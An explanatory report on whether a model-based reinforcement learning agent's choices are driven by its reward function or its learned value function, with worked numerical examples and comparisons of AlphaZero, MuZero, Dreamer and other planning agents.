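# Whether the value function or the reward function determines what a model-based RL agent wants and tries to do

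## What are reward, value and valence?

In reinforcement learning (RL), a branch of machine learning, an agent learns by trial and error from a number, called the reward, that it receives after each action. Sutton and Barto (2018), in the field's standard textbook, *Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a mobile robot that collects empty soda cans in an office. The robot gets a reward of 1 for each can and −3 if its battery runs flat and somebody has to rescue it. Over many rounds, it can learn to estimate how much reward tends to follow from each situation and use those estimates to choose its actions.

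Suppose the robot's battery is low, and it turns away from a room where it might find cans and drives to its charger. The usual answer is that it is trying to collect as much reward as it can over time, and recharging is a means to this. Another answer is based on the mechanism behind the choice. The robot turned because its learned estimate was higher for recharging than for searching. It received no reward at the moment it turned, and the rule that issues rewards played no part in the choice.

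For a can-collecting robot with good value estimates, it hardly matters whether we say the reward function or the value function determines what it wants. The answer matters more for agents that imagine long courses of action before they act, because they usually score those imagined futures with learned numbers, which can be wrong. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who models the human brain as an agent of this sort, argues in *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* that such an agent is generally trying to do something, but generally not to maximise its reward signal. He complains that even experts talk as if it were. Judging who is right requires fixed definitions, most of which are in the textbook.

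### Reward and return

At each time step t, the agent receives a description of its situation, called the state Sₜ, and picks an action Aₜ. One step later, it receives a reward Rₜ₊₁ and enters a new state. For the can robot's high-level decisions, the state is the battery charge, high or low. The robot can search for cans, wait for someone to bring one, or (on a low battery only) go back to base and recharge. The agent chooses its actions according to a policy, π, where π(a|s) is the probability that it takes action a in state s.

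The reward function is the rule that computes the reward. Sutton and Barto place it in the agent's environment, even when the hardware that computes it is inside a robot or an animal's body. They count anything the agent cannot change at will as part of the environment, and the reward computation must be beyond the agent's power to change at will because it defines the task. This holds even if the agent knows exactly how the rule works. It is a stipulation about how to set up the problem and does not guarantee that a capable machine could never tamper with the rule.

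One reward is a poor guide to how things are going, so RL works with the return, the discounted sum of all rewards from now on:

Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …

The discount factor γ (gamma) lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much later rewards count. With γ = 0.9, a can that the robot collects ten steps from now counts as about 0.39 of a can. With γ = 0, only the next reward counts. Discounting also keeps endless sums finite, so a reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ is 0.9. The return is the next reward plus γ times the next step's return, Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γGₜ₊₁, and the mathematics of value is based on this identity.

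When Sutton and Barto describe the agent's objective as maximising reward, they mean maximising the expected return. They also state a "reward hypothesis", that everything we mean by goals and purposes can be well thought of as maximising the expected sum of a reward signal. This is a proposal about how to write goals down, and it doesn't specify how the agent chooses actions internally.

### Value

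The true value of a state under a policy π, v(s), is the expected return of an agent that starts in s and follows π from there on. "Expected" means averaged over every chance event, both in the policy and in the environment. Because each return contains the next one, each value contains the values of the states that may come next. The Bellman equation, which bears the name of the mathematician Richard Bellman, expresses this:

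v(s) = Σ π(a|s) · p(s′, r | s, a) · [ r + γ·v(s′) ]

The sum runs over every combination of an action a, a next state s′ and a reward r. The term p(s′, r | s, a) is the probability that taking action a in state s leads to s′ and r, so π times p is the probability of the combination. The square bracket is what the combination is worth, which is the reward r plus the discounted value of s′. For a given policy, only one function v satisfies the equation at every state.

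The can robot shows what this does to a decision. Sutton and Barto leave its numbers open, so suppose that a search brings in two cans on average and a wait brings in one. Suppose also that a search has an even chance of running a high battery down to low, and an even chance of flattening a low one, and that γ is 0.9. Take the policy of searching on a high battery and recharging on a low one. The Bellman equation then gives

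v(high) = 2 + 0.9 · [0.5·v(high) + 0.5·v(low)]

v(low) = 0 + 0.9 · v(high)

and the solution is about 13.8 for high and 12.4 for low. Now consider the robot on a low battery. Waiting has an expected immediate reward of 1, recharging 0, and searching −0.5 (half the time two cans, half the time a rescue). Judged by the next reward alone, it should wait. Add the discounted value of the state that each action leads to, and recharging comes out at 12.4, waiting at 12.2 and searching at 11.3. The robot drives to its charger, for a reward of zero.

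The textbook's own numerical example is a grid of 25 cells around which an agent moves at random. Any move out of cell A gives a reward of 10 and takes the agent to the bottom edge of the grid, where each bump into the wall gives a reward of −1. Any move out of cell B gives a reward of 5 and takes the agent to a cell farther from the edge. With γ at 0.9 again, A has a value of 8.8, below its reward, and B has a value of 5.3, above its reward. This is because the cell the agent reaches from A has a value of −1.3, while the cell it reaches from B has a value of 0.4.

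An agent's reward can be high when its value is low. In an example from Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, an agent's reward at each step is its height above the ground. At the top of a slide, its reward is high but its value is low, because it will soon be at the bottom. If the agent is 3 metres up at the top, then 2, then 1, then on the ground for good, it has just received a reward of 3, and its value with a discount factor of 0.9 is 2 + 0.9 × 1 = 2.9. An agent that stands permanently on a 1-metre wall has just received a reward of only 1, but its value is 10.

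The reward function scores a single moment, and the value function predicts the total reward that will follow. Even a perfect value function would therefore give different numbers from the reward function in almost every state. The agent's value function is wrong when it doesn't match the true value function, which solves the Bellman equation for that reward function. Saying that reward and value "disagree" is shorthand for this mismatch.

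A mismatch is possible because the agent has to estimate the true value, using a table or a neural network that it adjusts as rewards come in. Sutton and Barto use "value function" for both the true quantity and the estimate; here the term always means the learned estimate. Either side of the dispute over what the agent wants could quote their comparison of rewards and values. Sutton and Barto call rewards primary and values secondary, since without rewards there would be nothing for values to predict. But in the same passage they say that an agent makes decisions based on values, because it seeks the states of highest value, not those of highest reward.

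### Models, actors and critics

A model-free agent learns values without learning how its environment works, by tracking how much reward tends to follow each state or action. A model-based agent also learns to predict its environment, and it plans by using those predictions to compare possible futures before it acts.

The prediction has two parts. The world model predicts the next state, and the reward model predicts the reward at that single step. Lecture slides from McGill University's *Model-Based RL* treat the reward as the easy part, a matter of regression: fit a function to the situations met so far and the rewards that came with them. The next state is harder. A model can produce the full range of possible next states with their probabilities, or one sample from that range, or an average over it. An average is the simplest to learn, but it is blurry, and in general the agent cannot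 chain such predictions together into an imagined future. (In work on language models, "reward model" usually means something else, a trained network that issues the reward during training and so stands where the reward function stands here.)

Sutton and Barto compare agents with and without a model in a maze of 47 cells with a single reward at the exit. A model-free agent needed about 25 trips to find a near-optimal route. An otherwise identical agent that replayed five imagined steps after each real one needed about five trips, and one that replayed fifty needed three. All three agents had the same reward function. But an agent that relies on a model can miss changes in its environment. In another maze, a shortcut opened after 3,000 steps, and the planning agent never switched to it. Its model contained no shortcut, and the more it planned on that model, the less likely it was to find one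 by chance.

The agent that Byrnes has in mind keeps a world model, a reward model and a value function as separate pieces of its program, each of which an engineer could point to in memory even without being able to interpret its contents. It cannot put hypothetical questions to the reward function. It learns about that function only by watching what the function issues when things actually happen, so when the agent imagines stubbing a toe, the badness of the imagined event has to come from a learned prediction. (A program that holds the exact rules of a board game is better placed, since it can compute who has won in any position it imagines.)

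Byrnes gives a reason for learning both a reward model and a value function. Suppose the agent imagines a sequence of events and its value estimate suddenly falls between one step and the next. The value function may be inconsistent there, or the agent may expect a reward at that step and have less to look forward to afterward, like someone who has just eaten a piece of candy. The agent can tell these cases apart only if it predicts the reward at that step separately.

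Many RL systems also have an actor, which selects actions, and a critic, which estimates how good those actions or their results are. The critic is the value function. It learns from past rewards, and the actor learns to produce what the critic scores highly. In an agent that plans, a planner does much of the actor's work by generating imagined action sequences, comparing their scores and picking one.

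This machinery lets us define wanting without referring to feelings. Byrnes prefers the word "desires", which he uses for everything that leads an agent to do one thing rather than another when both options are viable and under consideration. This includes both the wish to get out of debt and the urge to smoke another cigarette. He means actual working parts of the agent, not preferences inferred from its behaviour and attributed to it "as if" it had them. This report uses "want" in the same sense.

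The reward model, the world model and the planner all affect which plan the agent chooses, so the definition does not by itself settle the question in favour of the value function. It does tend to favour what the agent has learned over a reward function that is computed only after the event, because such a function can affect the next choice only through that learning. Someone who thinks an agent's aim is whatever its training pushes it towards may reject the definition for that reason.

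### Valence

Byrnes applies the same architecture to the brain. In his account, the brain's reward function is the set of innate drives, by which pain is bad and eating when hungry is good. *New version of Intro to Brain-Like AGI Safety* centres it on the hypothalamus and brainstem, deep below the cortex. *We need a field of Reward Function Design* says that the trained models it updates involve the cortex, the basal ganglia and other areas. Byrnes defends only a modest version of the claim that the brain does model-based RL. People have expectations about the world, those expectations inform their choices, and somebody who drops a ball on his foot and finds that it really hurts will probably not do it again. He does not think that the brain runs any algorithm from the published literature.

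Byrnes (2023), in *[Valence series] 1. Introduction*, describes a brain signal, which he calls valence, that has no exact counterpart in the can robot. Suppose a person thinks, "I could open the window now." Byrnes proposes that this single signal determines whether the person gets up and opens it or the thought goes away, though systems all over the brain contribute to the signal. When valence is positive, the thought stays and grows stronger, and if it includes an immediate plan to move, the movement is likely to follow. When valence is negative, the brain drops the thought and searches, partly at random, for another. He compares this to a bacterium that swims straight while its course is good and otherwise tumbles off in a random direction.

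Valence belongs to a thought, not to a situation or an action. Someone with mixed feelings about the gym may find the thought "I will keep my New Year's resolution" appealing and the thought "I will go to the loud, cold, smelly gym" unappealing, although both are about the same trip. A textbook value function can't represent this difference unless the state includes how the person is thinking about the trip, because it always assigns the same number to the same state and action.

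In RL terms, Byrnes calls valence "a kind of funny mixture" of value function and reward function. Like a value function, it reflects what is expected to happen later. A hungry person finds the idea of walking to get candy motivating because of the candy, not the walk. Like a reward function, it receives direct input from innate circuits, so pain signals lower it whatever the person has learned to expect. In the can robot, by contrast, the reward function influences behaviour only through learning. In the brain as Byrnes describes it, a sudden pain can also make a person drop their current thought immediately. Before applying an argument about the value function to valence, or the reverse, one has to check whether this difference affects the argument.

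In *Valence series Appendix A*, Byrnes sketches a mechanism in which valence is a weighted average of two signals. One is a guess from the learned value function. The other is "hedonic tone", roughly pleasure or displeasure, which comes from innate circuitry, though some of that circuitry's inputs are learned. The weights change with the situation. Nearly all the weight is on the learned guess when someone is working on a maths problem in her head, but much more of it is on the innate signal when a thirsty person has just felt water on his tongue. Byrnes put the chance that he would come to see the appendix as importantly wrong within a year or two at perhaps 30%.

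The average does explain how valence can differ from pleasure. A person who feels cold goes upstairs to fetch a sweater. The climb is slightly unpleasant, but her thought is "I'm getting a sweater", which includes the warmth, and the positive guess outweighs the displeasure. A thought can also have negative valence without being painful, as when someone simplifying an equation considers subtracting 3 from both sides, sees that it won't help and drops the idea.

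When people do things they dread, Byrnes argues, something in the plan must have moved them, if only the prospect of getting it over with, and this was enough to make the thought positive on the whole. He concedes that "we do things exactly when they're positive-valence" should feel almost tautological. No example of reluctant action could therefore refute it. Only his claim that the brain contains one signal with this job could turn out false.

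All of this is Byrnes's own usage, and "valence" is not a standard RL term. The word is older in emotion research and is used more loosely there. *Appraising Valence* (Colombetti, 2005) found that it has many uses, most of which concern the positive or negative character of an emotion or of some aspect of one. *The role of hedonics in the Human Affectome* (2019), a review in affective neuroscience, treats pleasure and displeasure as the valence of feelings, which is very close to what Byrnes wants to distinguish from valence.

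The table sets his term beside the three from RL, for an agent that cannot query its reward function about imagined events.

| | Input | Output | Who or what sets it | When it is consulted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward function | What actually happens at a step; in Byrnes's account of the brain, also bodily signals and thoughts | One number for that step | The designer; in animals, evolution | At each step of actual experience, never for imagined steps |
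| Reward model | A state and action, real or imagined | The predicted reward for that single step | Learning, from rewards the agent has received | During planning, for each imagined step |
| Value function (critic) | A state, action or plan, real or imagined | One number: the estimated return from there on | Learning, from rewards and from later value estimates | When the agent compares actions or plans, and again when it learns |
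| Valence (Byrnes) | The thought now in mind, together with innate signals such as pain | One signal: positive keeps the thought, negative drops it | Learned value estimates and innate circuits jointly | Continually, for whatever thought is present |

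## Which function does a planning agent consult when it compares plans?

A planner has to reduce each imagined future to one number before it can pick a winner. The standard way is to add up the predicted rewards for the steps it imagines and then add the value function's estimate of everything after them:

score = Σ γᵗ·rₜ + γᴴ·V(end)

The sum runs over the imagined steps, from t = 0 to t = H − 1, where H is the planning horizon and rₜ is the predicted reward at step t. V(end) is the value of the final imagined state. The reward function itself appears in the formula only if the agent has a copy of it that can score imagined events.

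Agents differ a good deal in how much they rely on each part of the formula. The game-playing program AlphaZero relies almost entirely on V, while some agents for robot control have no V.

### One move in AlphaZero

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes how AlphaZero learned chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go by playing against itself, given only the rules. AlphaZero receives a reward only at the end of each game, with no discounting. The reward is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss.

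A chess player has about 35 legal moves at each turn, and a game lasts about 80 turns, so no program can search every line of play to its end. Older chess programs stop partway and score the position with a formula that experts tuned by hand, which counts factors such as material and king safety. AlphaZero instead uses a neural network that takes in a position and outputs a probability for each move (the policy) and a single number v that estimates how the game will end (the value function).

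On each turn, AlphaZero runs many simulations (800 per move during training), each of which starts from the current position and adds to a growing tree of possible continuations. At each position in the tree, the search follows the move with the highest sum of its average score so far and a bonus. The bonus is larger for moves to which the policy network assigns a higher probability, and it shrinks each time the search tries the move. When the simulation reaches a position that is not yet in the tree, the network evaluates it once, producing a value v that the search includes in the average score of every move on the path there. After the last simulation, AlphaZero plays the move that it has tried most often.

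The search uses the rules of the game to determine which moves are legal and what position each one produces. It also uses them to recognise a finished game, where it takes the true result instead of the network's estimate. For example, three simulations might pass through the same knight move. Two stop in unfinished positions that the network values at 0.2 and 0.4, and the third ends in checkmate, which counts as 1. The move's average value is then about 0.53, and the 1 in that average comes from the reward function.

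The true result of a game matters to AlphaZero's search only when the end is near. In its match against the chess program Stockfish, AlphaZero examined about 80,000 positions a second and had a minute per move, which allows nearly 5 million positions. This is a tiny fraction of the possible continuations from an opening position, and few if any of the positions examined will be finished games. AlphaZero didn't always play to the end, because Silver and colleagues let it resign once its value function put its chance of winning below 5%.

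The policy network also affects the choice, because it steers the search. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) gives the bonus formula for AlphaZero's successor, MuZero, which keeps AlphaZero's constants for board games. After 100 simulations, an untried move with a policy probability of 0.1 has a bonus of about 1.25, more than enough for the search to examine it when average scores lie between 0 and 1. An untried move with a probability of 0.001 has a bonus of about 0.013, so the search may never examine it, however good it is. If wanting is whatever makes an agent choose one plan over another, the policy network helps determine what AlphaZero wants, along with the value function.

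How AlphaZero works is well documented, but people disagree about whether to describe it as an optimiser of reward.

### The random games in AlphaGo

Some of the confusion in online arguments about AlphaZero comes from its ancestor AlphaGo, which did something different at the leaves of its tree, the positions where a simulation stops. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search*, had AlphaGo evaluate each leaf twice. A value network estimated the result, and the program also played the game out to the end at high speed and noted who won. It then mixed the two numbers:

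V(leaf) = (1 − λ)·v + λ·z

Here v is the network's estimate, z is the result of the quick game (called a rollout), and λ sets their relative weights. If λ is 0.5, the network values a leaf at 0.6, and the rollout ends in a loss (−1), the leaf's score is −0.2.

AlphaGo therefore applied the real scoring rule to an imagined game, called a rollout, at every leaf, even on the first move. It sampled the moves in each rollout from a small policy trained on the moves of human players. This policy took 2 microseconds to choose a move, compared with 3 milliseconds for the full policy network, but it matched the human expert's move only 24.2% of the time. A rollout thus gave the exact result of a game between two weak players, while the value network estimated the result of a game between two strong ones.

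AlphaGo played well using either method alone, but it played better using both. With only the value network, it was stronger than every other Go program. The version that weighted the two methods equally won at least 95% of its games against the other variants.

AlphaGo Zero, introduced by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017), evaluates each leaf with its network and plays no rollouts, the quick games that earlier versions used. Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, list this change among the program's main differences from those versions. AlphaZero then used the same design for chess and shogi. It therefore does not compare plans by playing them out to the end to see their real outcomes, a description that fits the AlphaGo of 2016.

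### MuZero

AlphaZero can recognise an imagined checkmate because it has the rules of the game. MuZero plans without the rules, so it has to learn from experience what its actions lead to, as an agent in the physical world would. Schrittwieser and colleagues tested it on Go, chess and shogi, and on 57 Atari video games, where it can score at any moment.

To choose an action, MuZero first converts its observations, such as the last 32 frames of the screen, into a list of numbers called a hidden state. It then searches a tree much as AlphaZero does. For each imagined action, a learned dynamics function uses the current hidden state to predict the next one and a reward. When the simulation reaches a new hidden state, another learned function outputs a policy and a value for it. The search then scores the path with the formula at the start of this section, adding the discounted predicted rewards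 along the path to the discounted value at the leaf.

Suppose an agent imagines a path of three actions with predicted rewards of 0, 10 and 0, ending in a state that its value function estimates at 120. With MuZero's Atari discount factor of 0.997, the path scores about 128.9. About 10 of that comes from the predicted rewards and the other 118.9 from the value function.

Beyond the current position, MuZero's search relies on learned predictions rather than ground truth. It checks which moves are legal only at the current position. If an imagined line runs past the end of a chess game, the search continues, and the network is expected to have learned to keep predicting the same value. AlphaZero used the true result whenever a simulation reached the end of a game, but MuZero predicts the result instead.

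The reward function influences MuZero through training. After each game, the training procedure adjusts the predicted rewards towards the rewards MuZero received. It adjusts the predicted values towards the final result in board games and, in Atari, towards the rewards of the next several steps plus a later value estimate from the search. It also trains the policy to match the search's choices. Trained this way, MuZero equalled AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it at Go.

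MuZero's hidden states need not resemble the game. Its model learns to predict only rewards, values and policies, whereas an ordinary world model learns to predict what the agent will see next, including scenery that has no effect on the score. Two screens that differ only in the colour of the sky can therefore share a hidden state in MuZero. Researchers call a model value equivalent if planning in it gives the same returns as planning in the real environment, whatever else the model leaves out or gets wrong. Nobody could write a reward rule by hand and apply it to MuZero's simulated futures, because a hidden state has no fixed meaning for the rule to refer to.

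A model trained for value equivalence may not achieve it. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) trained 80 MuZero agents on three tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, landing a spacecraft and playing the Atari game Breakout. It then compared the rewards each model predicted for a sequence of actions with the rewards the sequence actually produced. The predictions were very accurate for one or two steps, but the errors grew with the length of the sequence, even for the agent's usual behaviour. The errors were larger for sequences the agent was unlikely to choose.

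He and colleagues also let the agents search without guidance from the policy network. To see what the model contributed alone, they replaced the value estimates at the leaves with random play inside the model. Planning then worked to some extent on the cart and failed completely on the other two tasks. They conclude that MuZero's policy network also keeps the search among actions whose consequences the model predicts well. Their results concern one algorithm on three fairly simple tasks, and they warn against extending them to other agents. Still, the results illustrate that other learned numbers in the score can be wrong, as well as V.

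### Planning without a value function, and acting without a planner

An agent can also drop the last term of the formula. PETS (Kurtland Chua and colleagues, 2018) and PlaNet (Danijar Hafner and colleagues, from the same period) both control simulated bodies this way. They generate many random action sequences, predict where each one leads, keep the best, generate new sequences similar to those, and repeat. Then they carry out the first action of the best sequence and start again. Each sequence's score is the sum of its rewards over the horizon, which is about a dozen steps in PlaNet.

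PlaNet predicts rewards with a learned reward model. PETS does not need one, because its designers gave it the reward formula. It predicts the physical state that an action will lead to and applies the formula to that prediction. PETS therefore ranks plans with the reward function itself, though the predicted states may be wrong.

Even so, neither agent maximises the return, because both ignore rewards beyond the horizon. For example, the can-collecting robot's best choice on a low battery was to recharge. With a perfect model and the same numbers but no value function, it waits for cans if it plans one step ahead. It still waits if it plans two steps ahead, because waiting scores 1.9 and recharging scores 1.8. It needs to plan three steps ahead before recharging scores higher, by about 3.0 to 2.7, whereas with a correct value function it needs to plan only one.

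TD-MPC2, an agent for robot control by Nicklas Hansen and colleagues, searches over action sequences much as PlaNet does, but looks only three steps ahead. Unlike PlaNet, it adds a learned value at the end of each sequence. A learned policy also suggests some of the sequences. The rewards in the score cover those three steps, and the value function covers the rest of the task.

Dreamer, a line of agents that Hafner and colleagues developed after PlaNet, does not search when it acts. An actor network maps the current situation to an action. Dreamer uses its planning machinery only during training. The world model generates imagined sequences of about fifteen steps, a reward model predicts the reward at each step, and a critic estimates the reward that will follow the last step. The actor learns to choose actions that make the total of these predictions high. Deleting the critic after training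 would not change the agent's behavior.

Dreamer is therefore an awkward case for the view that an agent's value function is what it wants. The critic shaped all of the actor's tendencies, but it plays no part when the actor chooses an action. The reward function's influence on that choice is even less direct, because it passes through the reward model, then the critic, then the actor.

| Agent | What it consults when it acts | What it learns from in training |
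|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo (2016) | Value network and the result of a quick game, mixed at each leaf; policy network steers the search | Human games, then results of self-play |
| AlphaZero | Value network at the leaves; the rules for simulations that reach a finished game; policy network steers the search | Results of self-play; the policy learns from the search's own choices |
| MuZero | Predicted rewards along the path plus learned value at the leaf; policy network steers the search | Rewards received and later value estimates; in board games, the final result |
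| PETS | The designers' reward formula, applied to predicted states | Observed changes of state |
| PlaNet | Predicted rewards up to the horizon | Observations and rewards received |
| TD-MPC2 | Predicted rewards for a few steps plus a learned value | Rewards received and later value estimates |
| Dreamer | The actor alone | Reward model: rewards received. Critic: predicted rewards in imagined sequences. Actor: those rewards plus the critic's estimates |

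### How much of the score comes from the value function?

For agents that use the full formula, we can estimate how much depends on V by assuming the agent earns the same reward r at every step forever. Its return is then r/(1 − γ), of which γᴴ·r/(1 − γ) arrives after the first H steps, so the share of the return beyond the horizon is γᴴ.

If reward is steady, γ is 0.99 and the horizon is five steps, the value function's estimate makes up about 95% of a plan's score, even when the planner predicts those five steps perfectly. MuZero relies on its value function even more. In Atari it runs 50 simulations per decision, and each adds one state to the tree, so it can search at most 50 steps ahead (a little over three seconds of play), and only if every simulation extends the same line. Even then, at γ = 0.997, 86% of a steady reward would lie beyond the horizon.

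The figure holds only for a steady reward. If a task gives all its reward early, the predicted rewards can make up most of the score. AlphaZero, by contrast, has no discounting and no reward before the end of the game, so the score of an unfinished line comes entirely from V, however deep the search goes.

The same factor γᴴ tells us how much harm a bad value function can do. Assume a perfect model, and suppose the value function is never off by more than e, measured against the return that ideal behaviour would bring. Since the value estimate enters the score with a weight of γᴴ, no plan's score is off by more than γᴴe. In the worst case, the planner overrates a poor action by that amount and underrates the best action by the same amount, and it gives up 2γᴴe by choosing wrongly. It could make a mistake of this size at every step. Discounted and added up, the total loss is at most

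2γᴴe / (1 − γ)

This guarantee is weak. Suppose γ = 0.99, H = 5 and e = 1. An agent that earns 1 at every step has a return of 100, so its value function is accurate to within 1% of the return. The formula still allows a loss of up to 190, almost twice the return. To lower that limit to about 1.3, the agent would have to plan 500 steps ahead. Real agents do much better than this worst case, in which every error falls where it does the most damage. But the formula does show that a short horizon gives almost no protection by itself. If an agent like TD-MPC2 behaves well, it is because its value function is accurate in the states that affect its choice of plan.

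### Why planners find overestimates

An agent with γ = 0.9 and a horizon of 2 is choosing between two plans. Plan A earns a reward of 1 at each of its two steps and ends in a state with a value of 0, so its score is 1 + 0.9 × 1 + 0.81 × 0 = 1.9. Plan B earns nothing at either step and ends in a state from which the agent will never earn anything, but the value function wrongly assigns that state a value of 5. Plan B's score is therefore 0.81 × 5 = 4.05.

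The agent chooses plan B. The world model and every predicted reward in the comparison were correct. The planner also worked correctly, because B does have the higher score. It is hard to say that the agent was trying to get reward when it set off on plan B without adding that it was badly mistaken about where the reward was. Those who say that the agent wants whatever its value function rates highly don't need to add this. This is about the smallest case in which the two descriptions differ, and it doesn't settle which one is better.

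Deeper search can reverse the choice by replacing a wrong value estimate with a correct prediction. Suppose the planner looks three steps ahead instead of two. It extends plan B by one action, predicts a reward of 0 for that action, and reaches a new state. If the value function correctly assigns this state a value of 0, plan B's score drops from 4.05 to 0, and the planner chooses plan A, which scores 1.9.

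This works only if the error is confined to one state, but neural networks tend to make similar mistakes about similar states. Suppose the value function assigns 5 to every state beyond the end of plan B. Then the third step only multiplies the error by another 0.9, and plan B still wins, by 3.6 to 1.9. The planner has to look ten steps ahead before discounting shrinks the mistaken 5 to less than 1.9. A deeper search can also make things worse, because each additional step leads to new states, any of which the value function may overvalue.

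In practice, searching deeper usually helps when the model is exact. Silver and colleagues tested AlphaGo Zero with and without its search. The network alone, playing the move it assigned the highest probability, reached a rating of 3,055, compared with 5,185 with search. A gap of 200 points means the stronger player wins about three games in four, so the search must often have replaced the network's first choice with a better move.

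More search can stop helping when the agent has to learn its model. Schrittwieser and colleagues gave MuZero up to a hundred times its usual search time at Go, and it matched a search that used the real rules. In the Atari games, its scores stopped improving at around 100 simulations and then fell slightly, presumably because its model of those games was less accurate. Looking further ahead makes the agent rely less on its value function but more on its model's predictions, which get worse the further ahead they reach.

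A planner that picks the plan with the highest score tends to pick one that the value function overrates, even if the function's errors cancel on average. Suppose ten plans are all really worth 2, and a coin toss decides whether each plan's score is 1 too high or 1 too low. Each plan's expected score is 2, but the highest of the ten scores is 3 unless all ten are too low, which has a chance of 1 in 1,024. In effect, the planner searches for overestimates, although nobody built it to do so, and adding more candidates makes this worse because it gives the planner more chances to find a large error.

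AlphaZero's search partly protects it from its network's errors. Traditional chess programs use alpha-beta search, which scores a move by the best line available to each side, so a single badly overrated position can determine the score. AlphaZero averages its evaluations of all the positions it has examined after a move. Silver and colleagues argue that the network's errors then tend to cancel, whereas alpha-beta search carries the largest ones up to the root of the search tree. They offer this as a reason their kind of search may suit neural networks, but they didn't test it separately. Averaging also can't remove an error that all the positions share. If a network overrates every position with a particular pawn structure by the same amount, the average over a thousand such positions is overrated by that amount too.

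MuZero's policy network provides a different kind of protection by steering the search towards familiar actions. As a result, the search does little to explore unfamiliar plans, even really good ones.

### Newer systems

These designs are still in use, though the newest systems combine the parts in different ways. AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system described in *Nature* in 2025, applies AlphaZero's method to mathematics. Its network proposes the next step of a proof and estimates how promising each unfinished proof is. Lean, a program that checks formal proofs, carries out each step and determines whether anything remains to be proved. As in AlphaZero, the learned value guides the search and an exact rule judges the finished result. An overestimated value can lose AlphaZero the game, because it has to choose a move while nearly all its lines of play are unfinished. AlphaProof can keep searching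 until Lean accepts a complete proof, so an overestimate wastes time but can't make a false proof pass.

Dreamer 4, from 2025, is a larger system with the same division of labour as the earlier Dreamers. Hafner and colleagues trained it on recorded play of the video game Minecraft, and it then practised inside its own world model. A learned reward model predicted every reward during this practice, so the ground-truth reward function played no part in it. Dreamer 4 then mined diamonds in the real game, a task of many thousands of actions, without having practised there.

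V-JEPA 2, which Meta released in 2025, uses neither a reward function nor a value function. It is a world model trained mostly on video, and one version of it controls a robot arm. The experimenter supplies a picture of the desired result. The planner predicts the outcomes of various movements and picks the one whose outcome is closest to the picture in the model's internal representation. It can't evaluate what happens beyond its short horizon, so for longer jobs, such as moving an object to another place, the experimenters also supplied intermediate pictures. These pictures guided the planner toward results beyond its horizon, as the value function does in TD-MPC2.

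In work on language models, a value function may be called a reward model. In rStar-Math, a Microsoft system from 2025, one small language model proposes steps towards the solution of a maths problem, and a second model scores the partial solutions so that a tree search can concentrate on the good ones. Researchers often call such a scoring model a "process reward model", but it is a value function in the sense used here if it learned its scores from how often a given partial solution leads to a correct answer. During training, the system can check final answers against known ones. On a new problem it has no answer key, so it has to choose between solutions using the learned scores.

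Language models can also reason without such systems, which are not clearly the best approach. When DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 in 2025, its researchers reported that they had tried a search in the style of AlphaZero but had not got it to work well. Text offers far more possible continuations than chess does, and they found it hard to train a value model good enough to guide the search. R1 instead writes out one long line of reasoning, and DeepSeek trained it without a critic. No separate part of such a model scores plans, so it is hard to say which function it consults when it compares them.

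## How does reward shape the value function, and when does the match fail?

In an agent that plans with a value function, the reward function affects most choices indirectly, by training the numbers that go into the scores. The standard training rule is temporal-difference (TD) learning. After each step, the agent can make a better-informed estimate of the state it has just left, using the reward it received and the value of the state it has reached. The gap between this new estimate and the old one is the TD error:

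δ = R + γ·V(s′) − V(s)

The agent then moves the old estimate part of the way towards the new one:

V(s) ← V(s) + α·δ

The step size α lies between 0 and 1. A positive error means the step went better than the agent had estimated, so the agent raises its estimated value of the state it just left.

Suppose an agent repeatedly walks through three rooms, A, B and C, in that order. It receives a reward of 1 for leaving C, which ends the trip, and no reward for leaving A or B. The discount factor γ is 0.9, the learning rate α is 0.5, and the values of all three rooms start at 0.

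On the first trip, the agent learns nothing in A or B, because it receives no reward there and the next room has a value of 0. When it leaves C, the error is 1, so C's value rises to 0.5. On the second trip, the agent still gets no reward for leaving B, but it enters a room with a value of 0.5. The error is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, so B's value rises to 0.225. A's value starts to rise on the third trip.

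| After trip | V(A) | V(B) | V(C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.23 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.88 |
| 5 | 0.41 | 0.73 | 0.97 |
| 10 | 0.77 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| True value | 0.81 | 0.90 | 1.00 |

Sutton and Barto describe temporal-difference learning as learning "a guess from a guess". Their example is a commuter who expects a 30-minute drive home. After 25 minutes she is stuck in traffic and expects to need another 25. She can learn that 30 minutes was too optimistic before she gets home.

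Even though the agent learns from its own guesses, its estimates converge on the true values if the policy stays fixed, the agent keeps a separate estimate for each state and keeps visiting every state, and the step size α shrinks at a suitable rate. Most mismatches between reward and value involve breaking one of these conditions.

### What it means for reward and value to agree

The estimates settle when the TD error averages zero in every state, which is another way of stating the Bellman equation.

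Steven Byrnes wrote that the value function will differ from the reward function, if only because the two take different inputs. Abram Demski replied online that this difference didn't matter, because nobody wants them to be equal. He said we want a value function that solves the Bellman equation for the reward function and the agent's world model or, ideally, the real world.

Byrnes answered with an extreme case, in which a planner imagines a long future and the value function scores all of it at once. He thought the value function ought to become a copy of the reward function in that case. Demski disagreed. For an imagined trip to the candy store, the reward function would give a number for each moment, with a high one during the eating, while the value function would give a single number for the whole plan. That number should account for the slump after the candy even if the imagined trip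 ended before it. Byrnes conceded that he had carelessly switched between predictions of reward and predictions of summed reward, and agreed to say instead that the value function may differ from the expected sum of rewards.

A value function can satisfy the Bellman equation perfectly in the agent's model but not in the real environment. If the model leaves out a cliff, for example, an agent following that value function can walk off it. A value function that agrees with a badly chosen reward function will also reproduce the reward function's flaws.

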